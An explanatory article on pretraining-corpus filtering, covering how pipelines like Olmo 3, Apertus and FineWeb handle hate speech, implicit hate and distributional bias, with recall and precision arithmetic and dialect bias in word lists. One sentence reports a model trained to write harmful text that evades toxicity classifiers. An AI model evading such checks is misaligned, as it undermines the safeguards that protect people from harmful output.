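# Undetected bias in pretraining corpora: how hate speech and biased hiring data pass through filtering and affect what language models write

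## What is a pretraining corpus, how is it filtered, and what counts as bias in it?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. It learns these probabilities from its pretraining corpus, an enormous body of existing writing. Training on this corpus produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on examples, preferences or rewards. Because a model learns prejudices from its corpus along with grammar, at least to some degree, developers filter the corpus before pretraining. Undetected bias is the hostility or skew toward groups of people that remains after filtering without the developers knowing.

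### How developers make a corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Its crawler fetched 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains between August 7 and August 20, 2026 (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). A corpus combines many such snapshots. FineWeb, for example, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 of them (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Developers often add other material to the web pages. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, web pages supply 76% of the tokens, and academic papers, computer code and mathematics supply most of the rest (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

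Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, whatever those pages contain. The Swiss developers of the open model Apertus apply these instructions retroactively. If a site barred AI crawlers as of January 2025, they drop its pages from every crawl since 2013. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that this removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

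A crawled page is raw HTML, full of menus and advertisements, and an extraction program keeps the main text. Developers usually then apply a blocklist of web addresses meant to exclude spam and pornography. Next, a small classifier identifies the language; FineWeb and Olmo 3 both keep a page only if it scores at least 0.65 for English. Simple rules drop pages that are very short or very long, have too few letters relative to other characters, or repeat themselves.

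Ettinger and colleagues counted what each step removed from their initial 252.6 billion documents. The length rules removed about 40% of the pool, the symbol rules 22% and the repetition rules 12.5%. The address blocklist, the early step most closely connected to offensive content, removed only 0.9%, and it is not designed to target hate speech.

Many of the 38.7 billion remaining documents were duplicates. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion. To find near-copies, the software split each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens and compared compact fingerprints of those runs, so two copies of a news story would match even if their page headers differed. Removing the near-copies left 9.8 billion documents, and a final check for repeated passages reduced that to 9.7 billion.

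A quality filter is a model that scores how closely a page resembles text somebody has chosen as good. For Olmo 3, the good text was instructions, conversations with chatbots, and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The developers divided the web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands. Their example curve drops the bottom 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times in the training mix. To build a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a classifier on the grades and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

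Developers who filter for toxicity tend to do it last. The Apertus team trained one classifier for each of nine languages on documents that annotators had scored for bias by race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and ability, and for violence and abuse. Any document with a score above zero was used as an example of toxic text. A general language model turns each web page into a list of numbers, a small neural network turns the numbers into a toxicity score, and the developers delete the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. They exempt code, mathematics and two collections of educational text, on the grounds that earlier selection has already filtered those. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept the same toxicity filters for the successor model's text. The steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for Olmo 3's web pages do not include a toxicity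 classifier.

The order of the filtering steps varies somewhat. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual sequence as quality filtering, then removal of duplicates, then toxicity filtering. The pipeline for *CuraWeb* (2026), another English corpus, removed exact duplicates before applying its blocklist. But the core design of these pipelines is largely the same, as *FLUX* (2026) notes, and a kind of text that passes through one will often pass through the others.

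How developers choose their filters also matters. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models on different versions of the data and kept the filters that raised scores on eight tests of common sense, reasoning and knowledge. None of those tests measures prejudice, so a filter would not have been penalized for letting through more contempt for some group.

### Eight strategies against harmful text

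*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports, most of them on English language models, and sorts developers' methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining corpora into eight strategies.

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only collections that researchers already trust | BERT, an early Google model: Wikipedia and a corpus of books |
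| Document seeding | Use a signal from the web to pick pages | OpenWebText: pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes |
| Quality-based | Drop pages that differ too much from chosen good text | GPT-3, from OpenAI: a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText |
| Toxicity classifier | Score text for offensiveness and drop what scores high | The Pile, an open corpus: a program called profanity-check |
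| Rule-based | Drop text that contains a listed word | C4, a Google corpus: a public list of "bad words" |
| URL blacklist | Drop everything from listed sites | RefinedWeb, the corpus for the Falcon models |
| Human in the loop | Have people choose or judge the material | ROOTS, the corpus for the BLOOM model: volunteers drew up a list of approved sites |
| Safety policy | Filter by the developer's own policy | Gemini, from Google: a statement that the company removes harmful content under its policies |

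Several of these strategies have little to do with harm. Authoritative sources, document seeding and quality filters select text for its standing or style, so they exclude hate speech only when it is badly written or appears in a source with low standing. Another listed strategy, "safety policy", hardly describes a method. Stranisci and Hardmeier list no strategy for ten more models, including GPT-4 and Claude, because the models' reports mention none.

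The rule-based strategy uses a word list to remove any sentence or page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. C4's filter discards the whole page for a single match.

### Hate speech, toxicity and harm

Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group. It is implicit when it uses no slur or open insult. Toxicity depends on tone as well as content. Wang and colleagues quote a common definition, "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion." Cursing at a referee is therefore toxic but not hateful, while a classifier trained on rudeness may give a low score to a hateful essay that calmly argues some groups are naturally inferior. In practice, the two labels overlap. Four of the five categories in the Apertus "toxicity" classifier concern bias against groups, so it is closer to a hate speech detector than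 its name suggests.

Writers on fairness also distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group, as when a model makes every nurse in its stories a woman. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes something of value, such as a loan or a job interview. Stranisci and Hardmeier instead use "allocative" for the underrepresentation of groups, which is ordinarily considered a representational harm. The ordinary usage is more helpful for discussing hiring, because a corpus can misrepresent people on its own but affects who gets a job only when an employer uses a model trained on it.

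### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a filter performs. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are hateful, and a filter flags 80 documents, of which 60 are hateful. Its recall is 60/100, or 60%, and its precision is 60/80, or 75%. The filter removes 20 harmless documents and leaves 40 hateful ones in the corpus.

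A classifier's precision and recall can differ widely. Olmo 3's topic classifier, which sorts pages but does not itself remove them, had a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 0.575 for adult content on a held-out sample of 20,000 documents. Nearly nine in ten of the pages it labeled as adult were adult, but it missed more than four in ten of the adult pages in the sample.

A rule that deletes a fixed share of documents, like the 5% in Apertus, limits both precision and recall, however good the classifier is. If a share *p* of the documents is harmful and the developers delete a share *r*, precision can be at most *p*/*r* and recall at most *r*/*p* (and neither can exceed 1). When 1% of documents are harmful, deleting 5% gives a precision of at most 20%, since at least four-fifths of the deleted documents are harmless. When 8% are harmful, recall is at most 62.5%.

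### Three ways for bias to go undetected

Bias can get through filtering because a filter misses text it was designed to catch, because no filter looks for that kind of bias, or because the bias appears only across many documents and no single one contains anything to catch. Three invented documents illustrate the difference.

Several stages of filtering could remove a forum post that calls immigrants by a slur. A blocklist removes it if the forum's address is listed, though such lists mostly contain pornography and spam sites. If the post is alone on its page, length rules may delete it by accident. A word list like C4's discards the whole page, including any replies that object to the slur. A quality filter would probably rank the page low, and a toxicity classifier would probably give it a high score. If the post still gets through, perhaps because its writer misspelled the slur, a filter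 has missed the kind of text it was built to catch. Researchers can at least measure such failures by having people label a sample of the corpus and then calculating recall.

Filtering can miss a polite, well-written article about work habits that calls an ethnic group lazy. If the article appears on a respectable site, the blocklist does not apply. The rules against junk don't remove it, because its sentences are complete and its paragraphs are long. A word list doesn't catch it, because "lazy" is not an obscenity. The quality filter may even cause the article to be repeated, since under a scheme like Olmo 3's a page that resembles good explanatory prose can enter the training mix several times. If other sites have copied the article, deduplication removes the extra copies but keeps one.

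Only a toxicity classifier could be expected to remove this article for what it says, and only if the classifier's training labels cover prejudice as well as rudeness. Apertus has such a classifier, which may catch or miss the article. Olmo 3's pipeline has no filter that targets this kind of article. The same text can therefore go undetected in both corpora for different reasons, and Apertus would need a better classifier while Olmo 3 would need to add one. Even in Apertus, the article would escape the classifier if it belonged to one of the exempt educational collections, and a schoolbook tone would make it more likely to be included in one.

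The last document is the staff page of an engineering company, with twenty short biographies. The seventeen engineers are all men, and the three women work in reception and personnel. Every sentence is true and courteous. Apertus's privacy step would replace email addresses and bank account numbers but leave names and job titles. A length rule or a quality filter might drop the page for its style, but it doesn't meet any definition of hate speech or toxicity, and few people would want it removed. The problem arises when a corpus contains a great many such pages, in which engineers are mostly men. This is called distributional bias, a skew across many documents in how writers describe groups or how institutions treat them, even though each document may be unobjectionable.

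Filters that judge one document at a time cannot stop that kind of skew. Two steps in the pipeline work across documents. Deduplication compares pages, but only to find matches. Topic mixing changes how much of each subject the model trains on, and Ettinger and colleagues tuned their mix to improve performance on test tasks. Neither step counts who holds which job.

Researchers have to measure bias in a corpus separately from filtering it. Penedo and colleagues did a limited check of their finished corpora and found that FineWeb overrepresents words such as "man" and "christian." They judged that the skews by gender, religion and age were not strong. The most marked skew linked religion to intimacy, in phrases such as "christian dating" and "jewish singles." In FineWeb-Edu, "man" was instead associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy." The educational filter had changed what the corpus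 associates with men and women, although its makers had designed it only to find good teaching material.

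## How much hateful text remains after filtering, and why do filters miss it?

Estimates of the share of Common Crawl pages that contain hate speech range from about 0.2% to more than 6%. Much of that variation probably comes from differences in the tools researchers used to measure hate speech.

Luccioni and Viviano (2021) made an early attempt to measure hateful text in *What's in the Box?* They randomly sampled 1% of the files in a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2020, which left 5,835,339 pages after filtering by language. They then ran three detectors on the text. A list of hateful words and phrases from Hatebase, a database of slurs, flagged 6.38% of the pages. HateSonar, a statistical classifier trained on tweets and web forums, flagged 4.02%, and DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%.

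These figures are less alike than they look. The 6.38% is the share of pages with at least three listed phrases. That share rises to 17.78% if one phrase is enough and falls to 1.16% if ten are required. The detectors also flagged different kinds of pages. The word list found slurs, HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racial conspiracy theories, and many of DELIMIT's pages were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups. Each method found some clear hate speech that the others missed. But Luccioni and Viviano did not have people label a sample of pages, so there is no way to tell how much of the flagged 4% to 6% was hateful.

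They also tested a common kind of quality filter, which scores a page by how predictable its text is to a language model trained on Wikipedia. They divided the pages into thirds by this score. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.73% of the whole sample but only 0.08% of the best-scoring third. The share of pages flagged as hate speech changed little. DELIMIT flagged 5.77% of the best third, slightly more than in the whole sample, and HateSonar flagged 3.47%, slightly less. Presumably the filter works better on pornography because pornographic pages often read like lists of search terms, while people write hateful pages in ordinary sentences.

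### What remains in C4 and FineWeb

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) compared a million pages of raw web text from Common Crawl with a million pages from each of two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. They sorted the pages by five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page is Safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm without promoting it (such as a history of race riots), and Toxic if it promotes the harm (such as a page that urges readers to start a race riot). OpenAI's model GPT-4o labeled the pages, following a long prompt called TTP ("Topical and Toxic Prompt").

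| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all five kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Sexual content is much rarer in the filtered corpora than in the raw crawl, but toxic hate and violence is no rarer and may be slightly more common. Its share can rise even though filtering deletes many hateful pages, because filtering also deletes many other pages. Quality filters remove many shopping pages, for example, which Mendu and colleagues found are more common in Common Crawl than in the filtered corpora. If a pipeline keeps 10% of all pages and the hateful share rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, it has kept 15% of the hateful pages, so a hateful page was more likely to be kept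 than an average one.

The rise from 0.2% to 0.3% is doubtful, however, because labeling errors could explain such a small difference. Mendu and colleagues tested TTP on 491 pages that two experts had labeled, of which 43 were toxic for hate and violence. TTP found 61% of those 43 pages, and 73% of its flags for hate and violence were correct. It had particular trouble with pages that report a hateful statement or attack without endorsing it. The filtered corpora contain two to three times as many Topical pages on hate and violence as the raw crawl, so TTP has more chances to mislabel such pages there. The safer conclusion is that filtering shows no sign of having reduced the share of hateful pages.

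That result is less surprising given the filters FineWeb applied. Besides the usual address blocklist and rules on quality and repetition, Penedo and colleagues borrowed C4's rules against very short documents, placeholder text, curly brackets (a sign of computer code), and lines about JavaScript or cookie policies. They then added three rules about punctuation, repeated lines and short lines. C4's list of bad words is not among the borrowed rules they name, and the pipeline has no toxicity classifier. This conflicts with Mendu and colleagues' statement that both C4 and FineWeb filter out pages with hateful and sexual keywords, which is correct for C4, at least for the sexual keywords. According to FineWeb's documentation, blocking web addresses was meant to limit toxic text, but a significant number of toxic documents remain.

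FineWeb's hateful pages are therefore mostly text that no filter was designed to detect. The educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu probably removes some of it by accident. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on each corpus and found that the FineWeb model was generally better than the FineWeb-Edu model at predicting text from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist posts. This is only indirect evidence, since extra informal writing of any kind in FineWeb would have a similar effect.

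Some developers still focus their filtering on sexual content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how a new model's pretraining data was automatically filtered for personal information and "not safe for work" material. The model's developers say future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

### Word lists and quality filters

C4's word list is mostly about sex. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied it to web text, the words it matched most often included "sex," "porn" and "nude." They also tried a list of slurs from Hatebase, whose most frequent matches included "slave," "blacks" and "married to." The lists ignore context, so a history of the slave trade matches the Hatebase list, and a wedding announcement may too. Each list also misses hateful text that contains none of its words.

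Stranisci and Hardmeier tested these lists in a comparison of seven filters. They drew five samples of about 102,800 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They used software to find the names of people in the text and link them to Wikidata, a public database, mainly to see whose names each filter removes. They then ran the filters on the text that mentioned those people. Besides the two word lists, they tested three toxicity classifiers: Google's Perspective API, the profanity-check program, and a classifier from Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. For the other two, which were quality filters, they trained simple classifiers to distinguish 50,000 good documents from 50,000 random web pages. The good documents came from Wikipedia for one filter and OpenWebText for the other.

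The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. (The 90.5% comes from the paper's table; its text gives 93.5%.) The stricter OpenWebText-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore removed flagged sentences less often than other sentences. The flagged share of the text would be about a quarter larger after the stricter filter than before it.

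There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. First, "toxic" here means only that another automatic filter had flagged the sentence, possibly for containing the word "slave." Second, every sentence mentions someone notable enough to have a Wikidata entry, so the sample probably resembles an encyclopedia more than ordinary web text does. A quality filter might remove a larger share of hateful posts about people who aren't well known. Still, Luccioni and Viviano got much the same result with a different measure of quality and different hate detectors, so developers should not count on a quality filter to remove hate speech.

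### Classifiers on web pages

Toxicity classifiers are at least built to detect harmful text, but most public ones were trained on social media posts and comments, and they do considerably worse on web pages than their reputation suggests. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API and HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also built their own classifier, HarmFormer, from a small language model designed for long documents, and trained it on 253,000 web pages that TTP labeled.

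| Classifier | What it had to find | Who labeled the test pages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Toxic pages of any kind | Two experts | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| HateBERT | Toxic pages of any kind | TTP | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| HarmFormer | Toxic hate and violence | TTP | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| TTP itself | Toxic hate and violence | Two experts | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not form a ranking. HateBERT's recall of 0.29 looks very low, but its test included pornography, drug sales and self-harm, which it was not trained to detect. HarmFormer's 0.44 is more worrying because the classifier was built for this task. It missed the most in the hate and violence category, while its recall for sexual content was 0.88.

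The 0.44 score probably overstates the share of hateful pages that HarmFormer finds. It measures how many of the pages TTP labeled as hateful HarmFormer also found, and TTP finds only about 61% of hateful pages. If HarmFormer found none of the pages that TTP misses, its recall on all hateful pages would be roughly 0.44 × 0.61, or 27%. The true figure is likely between 27% and 44%, though TTP's false alarms make this estimate rough.

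Long pages are harder to filter. HateBERT processes at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so it misses a hateful passage near the end of a long article. For Perspective API, Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and gave the page the score of its worst piece. This covers the whole page, but it makes false alarms more likely on long pages. It can also score a hateful quotation in a news report the same as identical words in a manifesto, because the sentence that condemns the quotation may be in another piece.

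Their results nevertheless suggest that unfamiliar material is a bigger problem than length. When they retrained HateBERT on labeled web pages, with the same 512-token limit, its recall rose from 0.29 to 0.78. Doubling the limit to 1,024 tokens in the model behind HarmFormer raised recall only from 0.79 to 0.81. On a separate set of single sentences, where length cannot matter, Perspective API's recall was 0.55, hardly better than on whole pages. Labeling web pages is therefore a better first step toward improving a filter than raising its token limit.

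Better training did not stop HarmFormer from flagging pages that described hateful words or acts without endorsing them. These pages made up most of its false positives. HarmFormer was trained on TTP's labels, which contain the same error.

Classifiers disagree widely about which sentences to flag. In one comparison by Stranisci and Hardmeier, Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the Dolma classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those the Dolma classifier flagged. Removing every sentence that any of them flags would catch more hate speech, but it would also combine their false alarms, and without human labels nobody can tell which effect is larger.

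### Hate without slurs

The hardest hate speech to detect contains no slur or open insult. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that current models flag explicit hate speech fairly well but have far more trouble with irony, euphemism and coded language. Sometimes recognizing the hostility also requires background knowledge about the world.

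Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, divide such text by what a reader needs to understand it. Some comments are clear from the words alone, such as the claim that a man got a job only because he is Black. Others leave the reader to work out the target, as when someone links a neighborhood's crime rate to the time "they" moved in. A third group depends on the situation for its meaning. "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" is friendly at a scout meeting but vicious when written to a member of a persecuted minority.

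Their detector uses a different procedure for each group. A small model handles the plain comments. For comments with a hidden target, a large language model first explains the references, and for those that depend on context, it tries to infer the missing situation. On Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets, this system correctly classified 69.6% as hateful or not, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4, 62.9% for HateBERT and an average of 50% for random guessing. On a second English collection, the system scored 82.3%, GPT-4 75.4% and HateBERT 68.1%.

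The new system missed the remark about the camp. It also missed a comment that a woman who had been promoted quickly "must really know how to communicate with male bosses." Wang and colleagues blame the positive words in both comments, and the second could pass for career advice. Current models may well be better at this than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but a newer model doesn't guarantee improvement. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with Gemini 2.5 in their system, accuracy on Latent Hatred fell to 61.5%.

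Commercial moderation services have a similar weakness. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five widely used ones. All five let through too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black," to predict hate speech. Relying on these words produces false alarms on harmless text that names a group and doesn't help detect hateful text that refers only to "them."

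Classifiers may also influence the text they later filter. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a language model for writing harmful text that toxicity classifiers rated as harmless, and the model learned to produce many varieties of it. People on moderated websites have a similar incentive, since a post that avoids the obvious words is more likely to stay up. If so, implicit hate speech will make up a larger share of the hate speech crawled from these sites than of the hate speech people originally posted. A toxicity classifier for pretraining data would then be filtering text that a similar classifier has already passed.

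More elaborate systems can reduce the number of misses. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a moderating model queries other models that represent particular communities. The system reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86, the average of its accuracy on hateful text and on other text. The remaining errors included stereotypes that are recognizable only with the relevant social and political knowledge.

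But such systems are slow to run on a whole corpus. Wang and colleagues' detector took an average of 1.84 seconds per comment on one collection, while a small classifier took 0.05 seconds. One machine would therefore need about 58 years to process a billion comments with the detector and 19 months with the classifier. Developers can run many machines at once, and part of the delay comes from calling a model over the internet, but web pages are much longer than comments. Penedo and colleagues needed only 6,000 GPU hours to run their small educational classifier over all of FineWeb.

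A cheaper language model may not adequately replace an expensive one, either. When Mendu and colleagues gave their TTP prompt to several models, recall on toxic pages of any kind was 0.79 with GPT-4o, 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 with Gemma 2, a smaller open model. They had written the prompt for GPT-4o, so the other models might have done better with prompts of their own. They had GPT-4o label a sample of pages, then trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on the labels. This is affordable, but HarmFormer also learns GPT-4o's mistakes.

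### What guardrail models find in text the filters passed

Another way to look for misses is to run a different kind of detector on text that has passed the filters. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, did this with guardrail models, which normally check prompts and answers for harm while a system is in use. They took 102,727 English pages from Common Crawl and selected sentences that mention a person's gender or region of origin. They ran four filters on these sentences: C4's word list, the Hatebase list, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT. They then gave three guardrail models the 257,210 sentences that none of the four had flagged.

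MD-Judge, one of the guardrails, flagged 2,948 of the sentences for "representation and toxicity," or about 1.1% of the text that had passed every filter. This is the only MD-Judge category that most of the filters also target. Among the other guardrails, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, and Qwen3Guard most often flagged nonviolent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics.

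The study does not support counting the 2,948 sentences as hate speech that the filters missed. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences in the audit, chosen to include many on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. They would have kept 91.3% of the text that guardrails had flagged and 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged, so the guardrails do not seem any closer to human judgment than the filters they were used to check.

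The students' verdict also doesn't prove that the sentences were harmless. Stranisci and colleagues asked whether the text should be removed, and told the students to weigh the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it, so a student could find a sentence objectionable and still want to keep it. One sentence accused the Democratic Party of using asylum as a cover to bring in foreigners and win votes. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails did. An annotator objected that removing it would lose a political point of view, while another reader might call it a conspiracy theory about immigrants. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.46.

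The 2,948 sentences are best treated as candidates for closer review. There may also be missed hate speech outside this set, because MD-Judge presumably misses some.

### The cost of false alarms

When a classifier scores text for hate speech, the developer sets a threshold and removes any text that scores above it. With a lower threshold, the filter misses less hate speech and deletes more harmless text. Because hate speech is rare, a filter that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless text can delete more harmless text than hate speech.

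Take a corpus of a billion pages, of which 0.3% are hateful, as in Mendu and colleagues' estimate for C4 and FineWeb. That makes 3 million hateful pages and 997 million others. Suppose the filter has HarmFormer's recall of 0.44 and wrongly flags 1% of the other pages. (The 1% is an assumption for the sake of the example.)

- The filter removes 0.44 × 3 million = 1.32 million hateful pages.
- It leaves 1.68 million hateful pages in the corpus.
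- It also removes 0.01 × 997 million = 9.97 million pages that are not hateful.

About 12% of the pages the filter deleted were hateful (1.32 million of 11.29 million). The deletions reduced the hateful share of the corpus only from 0.3% to 0.17%.

More generally, if a share *h* of pages is hateful, the filter's recall is *R* and its false-alarm rate is *F*, then its precision is *hR* / (*hR* + (1 − *h*)*F*). The same filter would have a precision of 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.01), or about 98%, on a test set in which half of the pages were hateful, even though its recall and false-alarm rate would be unchanged.

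The result is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate of 1%. TTP flagged only about 0.3% of FineWeb pages for hate and violence, so its false-alarm rate there cannot have been much above 0.3%. At a rate of 0.1%, the filter in the example would wrongly remove about a million pages and have a precision of 57%. It would still miss the same 1.68 million hateful pages, because the false-alarm rate doesn't affect recall.

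If 0.3% of documents were hateful, at most 6% of those deleted under the Apertus rule, which removes 5% of documents, would be hateful. Some of the rest would be toxic in other ways that the developers also wanted to remove. Developers can also do without a few percent of a corpus of billions of pages, unless the deletions mainly affect certain groups or subjects.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, provide evidence on this trade-off from tweets rather than web pages. They took 240,000 random tweets from September 21, 2022, and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The researchers then measured public hate speech detectors by average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds. A detector that ranked tweets at random would score about 0.7%.

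The detectors averaged 87.2% on a standard set of artificial test sentences and 40% on existing academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the random tweets. Even the best detector for each language or country had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%. Many of the false positives were tweets that were rude but not hateful, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech in order to discuss it, like the news reports that TTP and HarmFormer misclassified.

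Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much hate speech human moderators would find if they reviewed only the highest-scoring tweets. Reviewing the top 1% would catch 20% to 40% of it in most of the languages and countries. Reviewing the top 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most cases, though only 40% in Turkish. Moderators can release the harmless tweets after reading them, but a pretraining filter normally has no human review, so a developer who wanted to catch most of the hate speech this way would have to delete roughly a tenth of the corpus.

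### Languages other than English

Mendu and colleagues measured only English pages, so their 0.3% figure may not hold for other languages. In the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied, the share of hate speech ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

Detection also varies by language. With the best detector for each language, average precision was 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The larger amount of labeled data for European languages does not explain the individual results very well. English has by far the most labeled data but scored 10.1%, compared with 37.7% for French. The English score was almost the same as Arabic's 10.2% and slightly below Indonesian's 11.1%.

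Across the twelve languages and countries, Tonneau and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.76) between detector performance and how closely the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those in real tweets. They found no significant correlation between performance and the amount of labeled data. Political groups were the most common mismatch. In German, for example, they were the targets of 66% of the hate speech, but academic datasets seldom cover political hate. Some definitions of hate speech exclude political affiliation, and under those definitions a detector should ignore tweets that attack political groups. The correlation is also based on only twelve points, and some of the samples contained very few hateful tweets (31 in Kenya's).

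If the finding holds up, translating English training data would be a poor way to build filters for other languages. A classifier for India needs examples of hatred based on caste and religion, which a translated American dataset is unlikely to contain in the right proportions.

Wang and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that hate speech is easier to detect in English. Their detector correctly classified 69.6% of the English tweets in Latent Hatred, compared with 74.7% of comments in one Chinese collection and 91.3% in another. The choice of test collection seems to matter at least as much as the language.

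Smaller languages may have too little text to test a filter properly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, the multilingual version of C4, contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. The text in such languages is also much noisier. At a rate of 0.3%, hateful pages would account for about 1,800 of the Javanese tokens, or perhaps a handful of pages, far too few to measure a filter's recall.

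## Whose writing do the filters remove by mistake?

A filter can bias a corpus if its mistaken removals mainly affect particular groups. It may delete text by members of a group because of how they write, or text about a group because of the words that name it. Researchers have found both effects, but their size depends heavily on the filter, and several of the best-known figures need qualification.

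### What C4's word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without its word list and compared the two versions. The list had removed about 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). On average, the deleted documents were more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The list was originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where there is hardly any context to consider.

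The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

They then estimated the dialect of each document with a model built from 60 million tweets and census data. The word list had deleted 42% of the documents labeled as African American Language (also called African American English), a variety of English that many African Americans speak, compared with 32% of Hispanic-aligned documents and 6.2% of White-aligned ones. Some of this gap probably comes from words that are offensive in one community and ordinary in another, such as a slur on the list that many Black speakers use among themselves as a friendly form of address.

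Terms for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "bisexual," were more strongly associated with deletion than terms for race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay." They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of the deleted documents were about same-sex marriage or dating. That is a high rate of false alarms, but most of the documents in this small sample were the kind of text the list was meant to remove. Dodge and colleagues still advised developers not to use word lists on web text at all.

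### Dialect and toxicity labels

A toxicity classifier can use more context than a word list, but it learns what counts as toxic from human labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that these labels can be biased against African American Language. In their opening example, Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic, although speakers of African American Language understand the second sentence as equally harmless.

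The researchers trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labeled tweets. The first classifier wrongly labeled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American Language as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. The second wrongly labeled tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. Error rates this high are unlikely on ordinary web pages, because the first collection began with a search for listed hate terms and more than three-quarters of its tweets are labeled "offensive." That is less likely to explain the gap between the dialects, which was at least fivefold in both collections.

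Sap and colleagues also had workers rate 1,351 tweets to test whether more information would change the labels. Without information about the writer, workers said 42.5% of the tweets in African American Language could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. The experiment shows that a label depends partly on who the annotator thinks wrote the tweet. It doesn't establish which ratings were correct, because three-quarters of the workers were White and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

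Later work suggests that measuring accuracy alone can miss this kind of problem. Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, compared the predictions of 11 models with hate speech labels from white and non-white men and women. Some models predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence. Low confidence matters because a pretraining filter typically deletes text only when its score passes a threshold.

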